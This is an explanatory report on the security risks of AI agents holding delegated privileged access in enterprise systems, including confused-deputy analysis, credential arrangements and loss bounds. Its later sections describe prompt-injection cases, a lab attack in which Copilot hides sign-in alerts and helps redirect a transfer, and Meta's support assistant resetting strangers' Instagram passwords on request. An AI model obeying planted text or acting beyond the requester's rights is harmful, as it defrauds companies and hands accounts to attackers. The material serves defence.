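# Security Risks of AI Tools Holding Delegated Privileged Access in Enterprise Systems

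## What it means for an AI tool to hold privileged access

An AI tool is software built on a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) that can take actions in a company's systems. Companies use such tools to approve requests, send payments and administer accounts. An agent is an AI tool that chooses its own steps towards a goal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the usual build as a model, connections to outside software and data, a memory, and a planning procedure. The tool has the right to spend money or open accounts only if an employee or the company delegates that right to it. This delegation creates the security problem, because an attacker who takes over the employee's account can use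 the tool, and one who takes over the tool can use any rights employees have delegated to it.

### One invoice, from request to payment

For example, a clerk in an accounts department logs in and asks the company's AI tool to pay the March invoice from a printing supplier. The tool searches the mailbox, opens the invoice, finds the amount and bank details, looks up the supplier in the company's records, and writes a payment order with a payee, account number, amount and date. Before any money moves, the order goes to a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action the tool attempts. It might allow payments under €5,000 to suppliers already on file and hold the rest for a person to review. If the order passes, the payment system receives it with a credential, checks the credential and sends the money.

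In the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, a policy decision point works out a decision from the company's rules, and the enforcement point only carries it out. One product often does both jobs, but it matters more that the model does neither. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, that the model only proposes an action, and a proposal is not yet permission. Writing "ask before you pay" into the tool's standing instructions does not create an enforcement point, because the model that would have to apply the rule is what an attacker is trying to mislead. The survey also found no standard that forces every action through an independent check. A company can connect the tool directly to the payment system and rely on that system's own checks.

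A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority someone can grant, limit and record. The principals on the invoice's route include the clerk, the company and the account under which the tool runs. Authentication establishes who a principal is, as the clerk's password and phone prompt do. Authorisation determines whether that principal may take a particular action, as the €5,000 rule does. A tool can prove its identity and still attempt something that nobody allowed.

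Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, divide authorisation further into permissions, grants and approvals. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant gives an agent part of the user's authority for a task, under stated conditions and within company policy. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive step or to a wider grant. They also distinguish the functions a tool is able to call from those it is authorised to call, since the payment function can appear in the agent's menu without anyone having authorised its use for this job. Permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so the right to open the invoice does not include the right to forward it to somebody outside the company.

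### Tokens and delegated access

The credential that goes with the payment order is often a digital token, which lets its holder use a service without a password. In *Proof-of-Continuity*, a formal paper on how authority travels between programs, Gallo (2026) summarizes how such credentials work as "possession implies usability". A static API key, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request, works for anyone who copies it until someone changes it. Other tokens are harder to misuse because they expire quickly or work only together with a cryptographic key that the rightful holder keeps. Revocation means withdrawing a token, session or delegation so that it no longer works.

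Employees mostly encounter tokens through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users allow or refuse an application's request to read a calendar or send mail. Pressing "allow" creates an OAuth grant, which is a user's or administrator's consent for an application to access an account through tokens, within stated scopes. This grant is one form of delegated access, meaning rights that a person or company gives an AI tool so that it can act for them.

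Scopes are coarse, though. One that permits sending email does not record which message, to whom, or for what task, as Surapani and colleagues point out. In their payment example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and a sub-agent finds one at $847 and calls the payment service. A careful system would need to check that the money is for this flight and within the user's $1,500 ceiling, and to end the authority if the user cancels halfway. Limits on the amount are available today, at least in part, but the survey found no standard way to record the chain of delegation from the user to the sub-agent in the token, turn "cheapest flight" into a limit a machine can check, or withdraw the authority mid-task. The clerk's printing invoice has the same gap, because the payment system receives a valid token and an order but not the instruction the clerk typed.

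### Approving, paying and administering

A privileged account can approve, pay, change security settings or manage other accounts. The General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), a guide for US federal agencies, applies the term beyond IT staff. Its formal definition concerns security functions that ordinary users cannot perform, but the guide also covers managers who approve access, and its list of typical job titles includes both finance managers and domain administrators. Under the guide, a machine can also own a privileged account, so an AI tool that sends payments fits the description.

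The rights behind such accounts do different kinds of damage in the wrong hands:

- Approving. A manager signs off a new colleague's request for access to the payroll database. The signature moves nothing by itself, but other people and systems act on it.
- Paying. A finance manager releases a transfer to a supplier. The effect is immediate and may be hard to undo.
- Administering. A help-desk administrator resets a colleague's password. No money moves here either, yet whoever can reset passwords or create accounts can often get hold of an account that approves or pays.

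An AI tool that can reset the finance manager's password is a serious payment risk even if it cannot make payments itself, so the number of payments a tool can make is a poor measure of its power.

Long before AI tools, companies used separation of duties, which means that no one principal may complete a sensitive process alone. In the standard example, from NIST's *SoD* entry, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. A company can enforce the rule in advance, by defining roles that the same user may not hold together, or at the moment of use, as with a two-person rule that requires a second user to confirm. The federal control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page reproduces, adds that security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. The aim is to make abuse require at least two people acting together.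 If an AI tool prepares payments for the clerk and approves them for the manager, one program handles both halves of the process, which can defeat that aim without anyone breaking a written rule.

Least privilege is the rule that a principal holds only the rights its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two everyday examples of breaches: a calendar assistant that serves one person but can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The rule is harder to follow for agents than for ordinary software, because buyers pay for flexibility and nobody knows beforehand which rights a job will require. Surapani and colleagues would apply it at several levels at once: which functions the agent can call, whether the current step needs the chosen function, which payee and amount the agent may enter, how much data comes back, and how much authority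 a sub-agent receives. One way to follow the rule is just-in-time access, in which a system grants rights for one task and withdraws them when the task ends.

### The chain of principals

The clerk's request passes through more hands than the clerk can see. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers, which in the invoice case look like this:

1. The human user, here the clerk, whose request starts the work.
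2. The deploying company, which connects the tool to its systems, supplies the credentials and sets the rules.
3. The main agent, or orchestrator, which turns the clerk's sentence into steps.
4. Sub-agents, which the main agent starts for parts of the job. One might read invoices and another prepare payments.
5. The tool endpoint, the service that finally carries out an action. ("Tool" here has the engineers' sense of a function that a model can call.) The payment system is one endpoint and the mailbox is another.

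The user and the company limit each other's authority over the tool. The clerk may ask for something that company policy forbids, and the company may connect a function that the clerk has no right to use. Authority should only shrink as the tool delegates work, so a sub-agent that reads invoices should get no right to pay them. In real systems, authority often grows instead. The main agent summarises the task, the sub-agent receives a partial description, and the call that reaches the endpoint has a credential that identifies the program but not the clerk. The severity of this problem depends largely on whether the tool acts with the clerk's own rights or through its own account.

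The mailbox is both a system that the agent needs permission to read and a source of text, some of it from strangers, that enters the agent's working material. Most of what follows about misled tools depends on this dual role.

### Hardy's compiler

The pattern is older than AI. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounted a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about use of the programming language to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination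 for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy had trouble finding the mistake. The compiler could not simply refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them. The programmers could not have made it refuse SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code. A special check for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files unprotected. Hardy concluded that the code had been correct until someone added the licence. The compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file.

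A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Gallo reduces it to four conditions: the user lacks a right, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the right because of that request. The compiler example meets all four. None of the conditions requires a stolen password or a programming error, which explains why ordinary checks miss the problem.

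Tymshare tried a new system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer had no right to the billing file, and so would have had no such reference to hand over.

### What changes with an AI tool

An AI tool can be a deputy in Hardy's sense. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere on the company's machines. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the insider could not have deleted directly.

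The AI case is worse than the compiler's partly because an agent chooses its steps at run time. Hardy's program followed fixed code, so an engineer could have listed every place where it wrote to a file. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, and that different routes to the same goal involve different systems. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the printing invoice, and the agent cannot read the file, so it sends it to an outside conversion service. The agent has then disclosed a document to another company, which the clerk's permission to make the payment did not cover.

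A language model also receives the clerk's request, the company's standing rules and the contents of the supplier's email as one stretch of text, whereas the compiler received its file name in a slot meant for file names. Nothing inside the model reliably separates the text it should obey from the text it should only read. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the tool reads, and the tool treats that text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who, without logging in to anything, hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview.

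The article's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers have largely fixed that problem because a database can keep commands and data in separate channels. David C, who calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text. Training makes models less likely to obey planted text. Surapani and colleagues accept this but argue that a failure rate of a few per cent, while tolerable for the quality of an answer, is too high for an irreversible payment because the attacker can try again.

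They trace one such attack through the chain. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that needs no right to pay anyone. One message contains text that requests a payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction, and the sub-agent uses a valid credential to make the payment. The payment system has authenticated its caller correctly but cannot detect that the order began in a stranger's email. The attacker's gain depends far more on the authority the agents can use at that moment than on how clever the text was.

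An attacker can also misuse the tool without prompt injection, by taking over the clerk's account and typing the instruction openly. If the clerk was entitled to make that payment, Gallo's first condition fails and there is no confused deputy. The request comes from the right person's account and is within that person's rights, so it passes every check described so far. If the tool can do more than the clerk, the attacker gains that access too. The combined access of a hijacked account is everything an attacker can do with the person's own rights and the rights of every AI tool that person can direct. A list of the clerk's own permissions can leave out a large part of it.

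## How an AI tool's credentials determine what a hijacked account can reach

How much a hijacked account gains from an AI tool depends mainly on whose credential the tool presents when it acts. Comparing sets of rights makes this exact. Gallo treats a right as a pair of an operation and the thing it applies to, such as "read" and "the payroll database". Let P(U) be all the rights of a user and P(T) all the rights of the tool's own account. The union, P(U) ∪ P(T), contains every right in either set, and the intersection, P(U) ∩ P(T), contains only the rights in both. An attacker who takes over the user's account already has P(U), since they can log in and work without the tool, so their gain from the tool is whatever rights it adds to P(U).

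### On-behalf-of access

With on-behalf-of access, the tool acts with the rights of the user it serves. *Understanding delegated access*, Microsoft's guide for developers connecting applications to its cloud services, explains that a request succeeds only if the application holds the right scope and the signed-in user has rights to the resource. In the guide's example, Alice uses an application to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. The file opens if it is in her own drive and she has granted the application the file-reading scope. The request fails if the file is in a colleague's drive, even though the application has the scope, and without the scope it fails for her own files too.

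The tool can therefore use only those of the user's permissions that its granted scopes cover, so an attacker who hijacks the user's account gains no new access through the tool. This holds even for a tool with very wide scopes. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes an application with permission to update every user's profile in a company, and points out that an employee who runs it does not gain the right to edit colleagues' profiles. The attacker may well work faster with the tool, but has the same rights.

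### Own-identity access

With own-identity access, the tool uses its own account. Some jobs need this because they run when no user is signed in, such as nightly backups. ServiceNow, whose software routes requests for IT and other departments, lets an agent run either as a "dynamic user", meaning whoever invoked it, or as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. The AI user's roles "could be more than the dynamic user", according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*.

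If the tool carries out users' requests without checking whether they are authorized for each action, a hijacked account can reach P(U) ∪ P(T). A list of permitted users does not prevent this. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that customers often confuse control over who may start an agent with control over what it does once running. An access control list provides only the first. The hijacked employee is on the list, so the attacker can start the agent and use its full roles.

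Companies also create this arrangement by accident. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common mistakes in agents that employees build with Copilot Studio, its tool for making agents with little or no code. One is to leave the agent running on the personal credentials of the employee who built it (the maker). Every user of the agent then inherits the maker's permissions. If a finance director builds an agent to answer questions about payments and shares it with the department, an attacker who steals an intern's password can use the director's permissions through whatever functions the director connected. Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default. Makers can change this, though they get a warning.

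Some tools do not check who is using them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside services. Of the 7,973 live servers it found on the internet, 40.55% offered their functions without authentication. That figure overstates the danger, because most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records. In such a case, an attacker can reach what the tool's credentials allow without hijacking an account.

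### Checking every action against both

A company can keep the AI tool's separate identity and still allow an action only if both the user and the tool have permission for it. An attacker who hijacks the user's account then can't use the tool to reach anything beyond the user's own permissions.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) proposes this as a "compound identity". Each operation carries the user's token, the agent's own identity and details of the task, such as the incident that triggered it, and the system allows only what all of them permit. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, compute a similar intersection for each agent request. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department's area. The agent can read a design folder there because Bob can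 read it, the session covers the department and the hour is not over. When the hour ends, the intersection is empty and the agent loses access, though Bob keeps his. ServiceNow's "role masking" also uses an intersection, between the invoking user's roles and a list approved for the agent. It works only for agents that run as the dynamic user, so an agent that runs as an AI user keeps all its roles.

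Suppose a clerk can read invoices and request payments, and the tool's own account can read invoices, read payroll and send payments. With on-behalf-of access, an attacker who hijacks the clerk's account gets only the clerk's two rights. With own-identity access and no check on each action, the attacker can also read payroll and send payments. If the system checks each action against both accounts' rights, the tool can only read invoices for the clerk, so the attacker is limited to the clerk's two rights.

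| Arrangement | What a hijacked user account reaches | What a compromised tool reaches |
|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of access | P(U) | Everything that all delegating users granted |
| Own-identity access, no check on each action | P(U) ∪ P(T) | P(T) |
| Own-identity access, each action checked against both | P(U) | Up to P(T), or less if the check is outside the tool and needs fresh proof of the user |

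It is hard to tell how many companies are in each row. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that allowed multiple answers. Application or workload identities were in use at 52% of organisations and shared service accounts at 43%, while 36% gave agents a dedicated identity and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. 12% were unsure. These answers show which account appears in the logs, but not whether anything compares each action with the rights of the person who asked, which determines whether a hijacked account can reach P(U) or the union. Still, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey had 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, according to the Cloud Security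 Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

### The reverse case: a stolen store of tokens

On-behalf-of access looks like the clear winner until the attacker starts from the tool. Suppose 300 employees have connected an assistant to their mailboxes, and the assistant stores a token for each of them so that it can work while they are away. Write G(U) for the rights that one user granted. An attacker who copies the store reaches

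G(U₁) ∪ G(U₂) ∪ … ∪ G(U₃₀₀)

without hijacking a single employee. Microsoft's rule still holds for every individual request, since no token opens more than its owner could open. The damage comes from having all the tokens in one place, and it grows with each employee who presses "allow". A stolen own-identity credential reaches P(T) however many people use the tool.

The size of each G(U) depends on how the users delegated access. Ibrahim and Li distinguish full delegation, in which the agent can do anything the user can, from scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources. They also describe delegation that expires or applies only under stated conditions. An agent that works through a user's logged-in browser session has nearly full delegation, and the outside service may be unable to tell it from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a true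 on-behalf-of token identifies both the user who delegated and the agent. This helps investigators afterwards but does not reduce the access granted.

Programs that connect many users to their accounts are common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could test fully, 81 connected to users' accounts on other services, and all 119 had at least one authorisation flaw. Attackers have already stolen tokens in bulk from companies that held them for their customers.

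### The confused deputy as a test on a graph

The gap between a user's rights and a tool's rights is also where a confused deputy can arise. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the problem on a graph. Its points are people, agents, files, databases and other systems. An arrow from one point to another means that the first has permission to access or influence the second, and R is the set of all arrows. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user, and

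(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The employee has no permission to use the human resources database, but the agent does, because it performs administrative tasks there.

With the union, a hijacker gains the rights that are in P(T) but not in P(U). A company that removes these extra rights, or checks every action against both sets, addresses both dishonest employees and stolen passwords. If it does neither, even the most junior employee's account is worth stealing, because a hijacker can use it to get the salary agent's access.

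Siu and colleagues class the salary query as a failure of source authorisation, the requirement that agents take instructions only from authorised sources. But their formula for that requirement tests whether the source of an instruction is authenticated, and the employee has logged in properly. A system that applied only this part of the test would allow the query. The system must also check for the arrow from the employee to the database.

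### Two routes missing from a permission table

P(U) and P(T) list what each account can do now, and a company could put them in a table. An attacker may be able to do things the table doesn't list by changing the tool's configuration or by writing text that the tool reads.

Configuration problems predate AI tools. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed decades ago that it is generally hard to decide whether someone can acquire a right through a series of permitted changes, unless the system restricts which changes are possible (recounted in Parisel, 2026, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*). AI tools add many such changes. In ServiceNow's product, people with the right elevated role can edit an agent's access list directly. In Copilot Studio, a maker can switch an agent from the user's credentials to the maker's own, or turn off the login requirement unless an administrator has blocked that option.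 Microsoft describes a support employee who connects a help-desk agent to a company database and decides that it needs no authentication because only colleagues will use it. Security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates an agent like this.

If an account can configure the tool, the calculation should therefore replace P(T) with the larger set of everything the tool could do after any change the account is allowed to make. The result for on-behalf-of access may then no longer hold, because the attacker can switch the tool to another credential before giving it instructions. The set can also grow without an attacker. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approves to read calendars and later connects to email, files or payments. A review triggered by code changes would miss this because nobody deploys new code. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds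 a function or changes its description.

An attacker can also plant text for a tool to read, which does not require permission to use the tool. Parisel says that two agents have a "resource meeting" when one can write to a resource that the other can read, and the same idea applies to a person and a tool. Suppose an attacker has hijacked the account of a clerk who can edit the notes on supplier records, and the finance director's AI assistant reads those notes while working on the director's behalf. If the planted text misleads the assistant, the assistant acts with the director's rights. Every on-behalf-of check passes because the director is the user in that session. The P(U) limit on what a hijacked account can reach therefore covers only requests made from that account, not text the account leaves where someone else's tool will read it. Planted text does not always work, so the director's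 rights are an upper limit on what the attacker gains.

Parisel proposes a way to find dangerous pairs of agents in a company. The company draws its systems as a tree, with departments as branches, and scores how far apart two access rights are in it. If the departments are directly below the top, rights in different departments score between 0.5 and 1, depending on how sensitive the resources are, and rights that share only a department score between 0.125 and 0.25. The company links two agents if their rights score at least as high as a threshold it chooses, and if they can communicate or one writes what the other reads. Parisel notes that the score measures distance and not how harmful an operation is. This is a weakness for payment fraud, because a threshold of 0.5 would catch links between finance and engineering but miss those between two agents inside finance, where one might edit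 a supplier's record and the other pay the supplier.

### A controller and a payment tool

In a hypothetical company, the controller, who manages the accounts, can edit suppliers' bank details and request payments. A second manager used to approve each request and release the money. The company now has an AI tool that can approve and send payments of up to $50,000 through its own user account, and the controller can direct the tool.

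An attacker who hijacks the controller's account can replace a real supplier's bank details with their own, request a payment of $48,000 and have the tool approve and send it. The payment is below the limit, each account acts within its rights, and the attacker doesn't need prompt injection. The company's records still show two principals, the controller and the tool, so separation of duties appears intact, even though hijacking one account was enough to complete a process that used to need two people.

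The tool's own judgement does not replace the second manager's. Suppose the tool refuses any payment whose account number differs from the one in the supplier's record. An attacker who has just edited the record will pass this check because the numbers match. The comparison helps catch forged invoices from outside the company, but not fraud by someone using the account that maintains the records.

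The company also cannot solve the problem by allowing only actions that both the controller and the tool have the right to take. The controller may not approve payments and the tool may not request them, so P(U) ∩ P(T) is empty and the tool could do nothing for the controller. The company bought the tool to do something the controller may not do, so the union of their rights is more than a configuration mistake. When a tool's job is to approve a person's requests, the authority to approve them has to come from somewhere that person's account does not control.

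### How the odds change

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each manager's account has a 2% chance of being hijacked in a given year, and that the two chances are independent. Under the old process the attacker needed both accounts:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04% a year.

With the tool in place, an attacker needs only the controller's account, so the risk is 2%, which is 50 times the 0.04% risk when two accounts were needed. If each account has a chance p of being hijacked, the risk rises from p² to p, a factor of 1/p. The relative increase is therefore larger for companies with better-protected accounts. At 0.5% per account, the factor would be 200.

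Real accounts are not independent. The two managers probably use the same login service and receive the same phishing emails, and one administrator may be able to reset both passwords. The attacker can also use the first account to get the second, by writing to the other manager from the controller's real mailbox. Let q be the chance that the attacker also gets the second account in a year when they have the first. The risk of the old process is then 0.02 × q, and the tool multiplies it by 1/q. If q is 20%, the old risk was 0.4% and the tool multiplies it by 5. If q is 50%, the old risk was 1% and the tool multiplies it by only 2.

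Dependence thus lowers the factor from 50, possibly by a lot, because it raises the estimated risk of the old process while the risk with the tool stays at 2%. A smaller effect raises the factor, because the 0.04% counts any two hijacks in the same year, including cases where the company recovered the first account before the attacker got the second. The sources considered here contain no measurement of q for finance departments, so the factor of 50 is best read as the protection a company would lose if its two-person rule had worked as well as the simple multiplication assumes.

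The number of people who can direct the tool may matter more than any of this. If ten employees can each complete the fraud with it, and each has an independent 2% chance of being hijacked in a year, the probability of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For a hundred employees it is about 87%. These figures are lower too if hijacks tend to come in clusters, but they remain well above 2% unless the accounts are nearly always hijacked together. Microsoft puts sharing an agent with the whole organisation first on its list of mistakes, partly because an attacker with minimal access can get in through the agent.

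### A bound on the loss

How often an attack succeeds says nothing about how much it costs. For payments there is a simple upper bound, which uses a cumulative limit, meaning a cap on the total value of payments over a period:

maximum loss = the smaller of (a) the cumulative limit and (b) value per action × actions per hour × hours until cut-off.

Suppose the controller's tool can make six payments an hour, each limited to $50,000, and the company needs four hours to notice the fraud and cut off access. With only the per-payment limit, the company could lose $50,000 × 6 × 4 = $1.2 million. A cumulative limit of $200,000 a day reduces the maximum loss to $200,000 if the attack stays within one day. At this rate the attacker reaches the daily limit in 40 minutes, so a faster response reduces the loss only if the company cuts off access before then.

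A daily payment limit caps the loss for only one day, so an attack that continues past midnight gets a second day's allowance. If the hijacked account can raise the limit, the limit no longer caps the loss. The limit must also apply to all the tools together. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of two agents that may each make one purchase and so make two. In the same way, three payment tools with separate limits of $200,000 could lose $600,000. Even a shared limit can fail if two requests arrive together and the system compares each with the same remaining balance, so the system must reserve the money for each request before paying it.

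The formula does not work for data. A company can count the records a tool may read in an hour, but the value of a salary list or a customer file is not proportional to the number of records, and revoking access does not recover information an attacker has already taken.

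## What an attacker gains from a hijacked account that comes with an AI tool

An attacker who hijacks an employee's account can use its AI tool to search and write faster than they could alone, within the employee's own rights. If the tool runs on a credential with more access than the employee has, the attacker can also use it to do things the employee isn't permitted to do. If the employee administers the tool, the attacker can change its instructions, its connections or who approves its actions.

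### From one mailbox to a redirected transfer

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* describes a laboratory attack that the company, which sells email security, released in August 2026. The test used Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, though Barracuda expects other assistants to work equally well. The attackers start inside one employee's mailbox and proceed as follows:

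1. They have Copilot create a mailbox rule that hides alerts about unusual sign-ins.
2. They ask Copilot about the company's structure and the employee's current conversations, and choose the chief executive as their next target.
3. Copilot drafts an email to the chief executive in the employee's writing style, drawing on a real exchange between the two. The attackers add a link and present it as an invoice.
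4. The chief executive clicks the link and signs in through a page the attackers control, which captures the live session. The attackers can now work as the chief executive.
5. Copilot summarises the chief executive's recent financial messages within seconds. The summary includes a transfer of $247,500 that is waiting for final approval.
6. Copilot drafts a message to the finance team, in the chief executive's style, asking for a change to the payee's bank details. The finance team makes the change and sends the simulated payment to the attackers.
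7. Another mailbox rule diverts the finance team's replies, and Copilot helps the attackers find and delete the messages that would expose them.

The attackers gained further access rights only once, when they used a link and a fake sign-in page to capture the chief executive's session. Copilot had helped word the email. In each mailbox, Copilot could see only what the owner could see, and it made no payments. The finance team changed the bank details in response to an emailed request, and a phone call to the payee on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, lists independent verification of payments among the defences the researchers recommend.

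Barracuda scripted the attack, including the actions of the chief executive and the finance team. It did not repeat the attack without Copilot, or measure how often a real chief executive would click or a real finance team would comply. The test therefore shows that the steps can work in sequence, but it does not show how much Copilot increased the attackers' speed or chance of success. Barracuda sells the products that it says would catch this attack, and it acknowledges that the attack "is not fundamentally new".

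### How much the speed is worth

Attackers already have better ways to search a hijacked account than scrolling through its inbox by hand, so an AI tool should be compared with those. Microsoft Graph lets other software read mail, calendars, files and staff directories in Microsoft's cloud. Paubox's *Phishing campaign hunts payroll staff inside Microsoft 365* explains that someone with a stolen token can use Graph to list a company's employees and pull out particular messages without opening the mailbox in a browser. Microsoft has also described a group it calls Storm-2755, which took over employees' sessions at Canadian organisations and searched for payroll and human resources processes so it could steal money. A useful experiment would give one team of testers Copilot and another team these older search methods, and time both.

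An assistant probably has some advantage over a keyword search. It can work out who reports to whom from the tone and content of messages, and it takes less skill to use. It may also be harder to detect. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) says that attackers used to explore a company's files slowly, leaving a trail of access events that a competent security team could catch, whereas Copilot now does the exploring with the permissions of whoever is logged in. Varonis sells data security and gives no measurements to support this argument.

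The value of the time saved depends on how quickly the company responds. Suppose an attacker needs six hours to find the pending transfer by hand and ten minutes with the assistant. A company that ends the stolen session after one hour would stop the manual search but not the assisted one. If the company takes two days, the attacker finds the transfer either way. The assistant therefore helps an attacker most against companies that respond fast enough to stop a manual search.

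AI tools also help an attacker exploit many accounts at once. Someone with 200 stolen sessions can't read 200 mailboxes closely and would normally pick a few promising ones. With an assistant in each account, the attacker can search every mailbox for pending payments. This makes employees with no obvious connection to finance more worthwhile targets, even though the tool gives their accounts no new permissions.

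### Why multifactor authentication does not protect a live session

Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code or a prompt on the employee's phone. It did not stop the attackers in the fourth step of Barracuda's attack, because the chief executive completed the login for them.

In adversary-in-the-middle phishing, an employee opens a page that looks like the company's sign-in page, and the attackers' server relays everything between the employee and the real service. The employee types the password and approves the second-factor prompt. The real service then issues a session token, which the browser sends with each later request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again. The token passes through the attackers' server, which keeps a copy. The attackers can then use the token themselves, and the service doesn't require a second factor because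 the employee has already supplied it.

Attackers use this part of the demonstration in practice. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that used fake notices about workplace conduct to lead employees to such a page. The campaign targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organisations in three days of April 2026, according to Gridinsoft's *Microsoft AiTM Phishing Targeted 35,000 Users*. The user figure counts people who received the messages, not those who lost their accounts. Criminals can also rent the technique as a service. Microsoft reports that customers of one such service, Tycoon2FA, sent phishing messages that reached over 500,000 organisations a month.

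An assistant built into the employee's email or office software normally shares that software's login session, so an attacker who hijacks the account can use the assistant without logging in again. The assistant's actions then come from an account that has passed every login check. Requiring a second authentication factor at login therefore protects the assistant no better than it protects the mailbox.

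Some forms of multifactor authentication, such as passkeys and physical security keys, stop the relay. They tie the login cryptographically to the real website's address, so it fails on a lookalike page (Paubox, *Procurement phishing campaign steals Microsoft 365 sessions*). A one-time code isn't tied to the address, so attackers can pass it on as soon as the employee types it. If the chief executive had used a passkey with no weaker method as a fallback, the fourth step would have failed. But a passkey protects only the login, and malicious software on an employee's computer can still copy the token after a genuine login.

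Paubox notes that a password reset does not automatically end active sessions, so an administrator also has to revoke the user's sessions and refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that software uses to obtain new tokens. Otherwise the attacker may stay logged in and still be able to use the assistant.

### Tools that can do more than the hijacked employee

In Barracuda's test, the attackers used only the access rights of the two people whose mailboxes they controlled. Researchers have found that attackers can gain more on platforms where the AI tool has its own account.

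*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports a test of Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads machine-learning work across a group of computers. It is part of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running AI systems. Google attaches a service agent to the group, an account that Google creates and manages so that the service can reach the customer's data. The researchers found that a user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the group's main computer and copy the service agent's token. With the token, they could read and write in the customer's storage, logs and BigQuery, Google's database service for large analyses, but the token's scopes prevented them from changing other accounts' permissions.

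A hijacked Viewer account should only let an attacker look at some settings, but here it let them alter company data. No language model was involved, but the attacker gains in the same way as one who gives orders to an AI tool, by using an account with wider rights than the person who can reach it. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to remove the relevant permissions from anyone who doesn't need the computers.

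The clearest real incident comes from a consumer service. At the end of May 2026, people on Telegram began sharing instructions for getting Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of a password reset, and that vandals briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Sephora's account was also taken over around that time. The attackers had not hijacked an employee's account and had no rights to the Instagram accounts themselves, but the assistant was able to change those accounts and did so for strangers. A company's help-desk agent that resets passwords would pose the same risk if it acted for any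 employee who asked.

A flaw in ServiceNow's platform shows that an AI tool can make a hijacked identity useful even to an attacker who cannot log in. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that one of ServiceNow's chat interfaces relied on a secret that was the same for every customer. Anyone who had the secret could supply an employee's email address, and the interface would treat them as that employee without a password or second factor. Costello judged the impersonation to be a fairly small risk by itself. An attacker could send messages in an employee's name and might fool support staff, but could not see any replies.

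But the interface could also start AI agents. ServiceNow supplied its customers with an example agent that could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. Posing as an administrator, Costello had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in. The impersonated administrator already had the rights to do this, and the agent made it possible to use them through a chat channel that otherwise allowed little more than sending messages.

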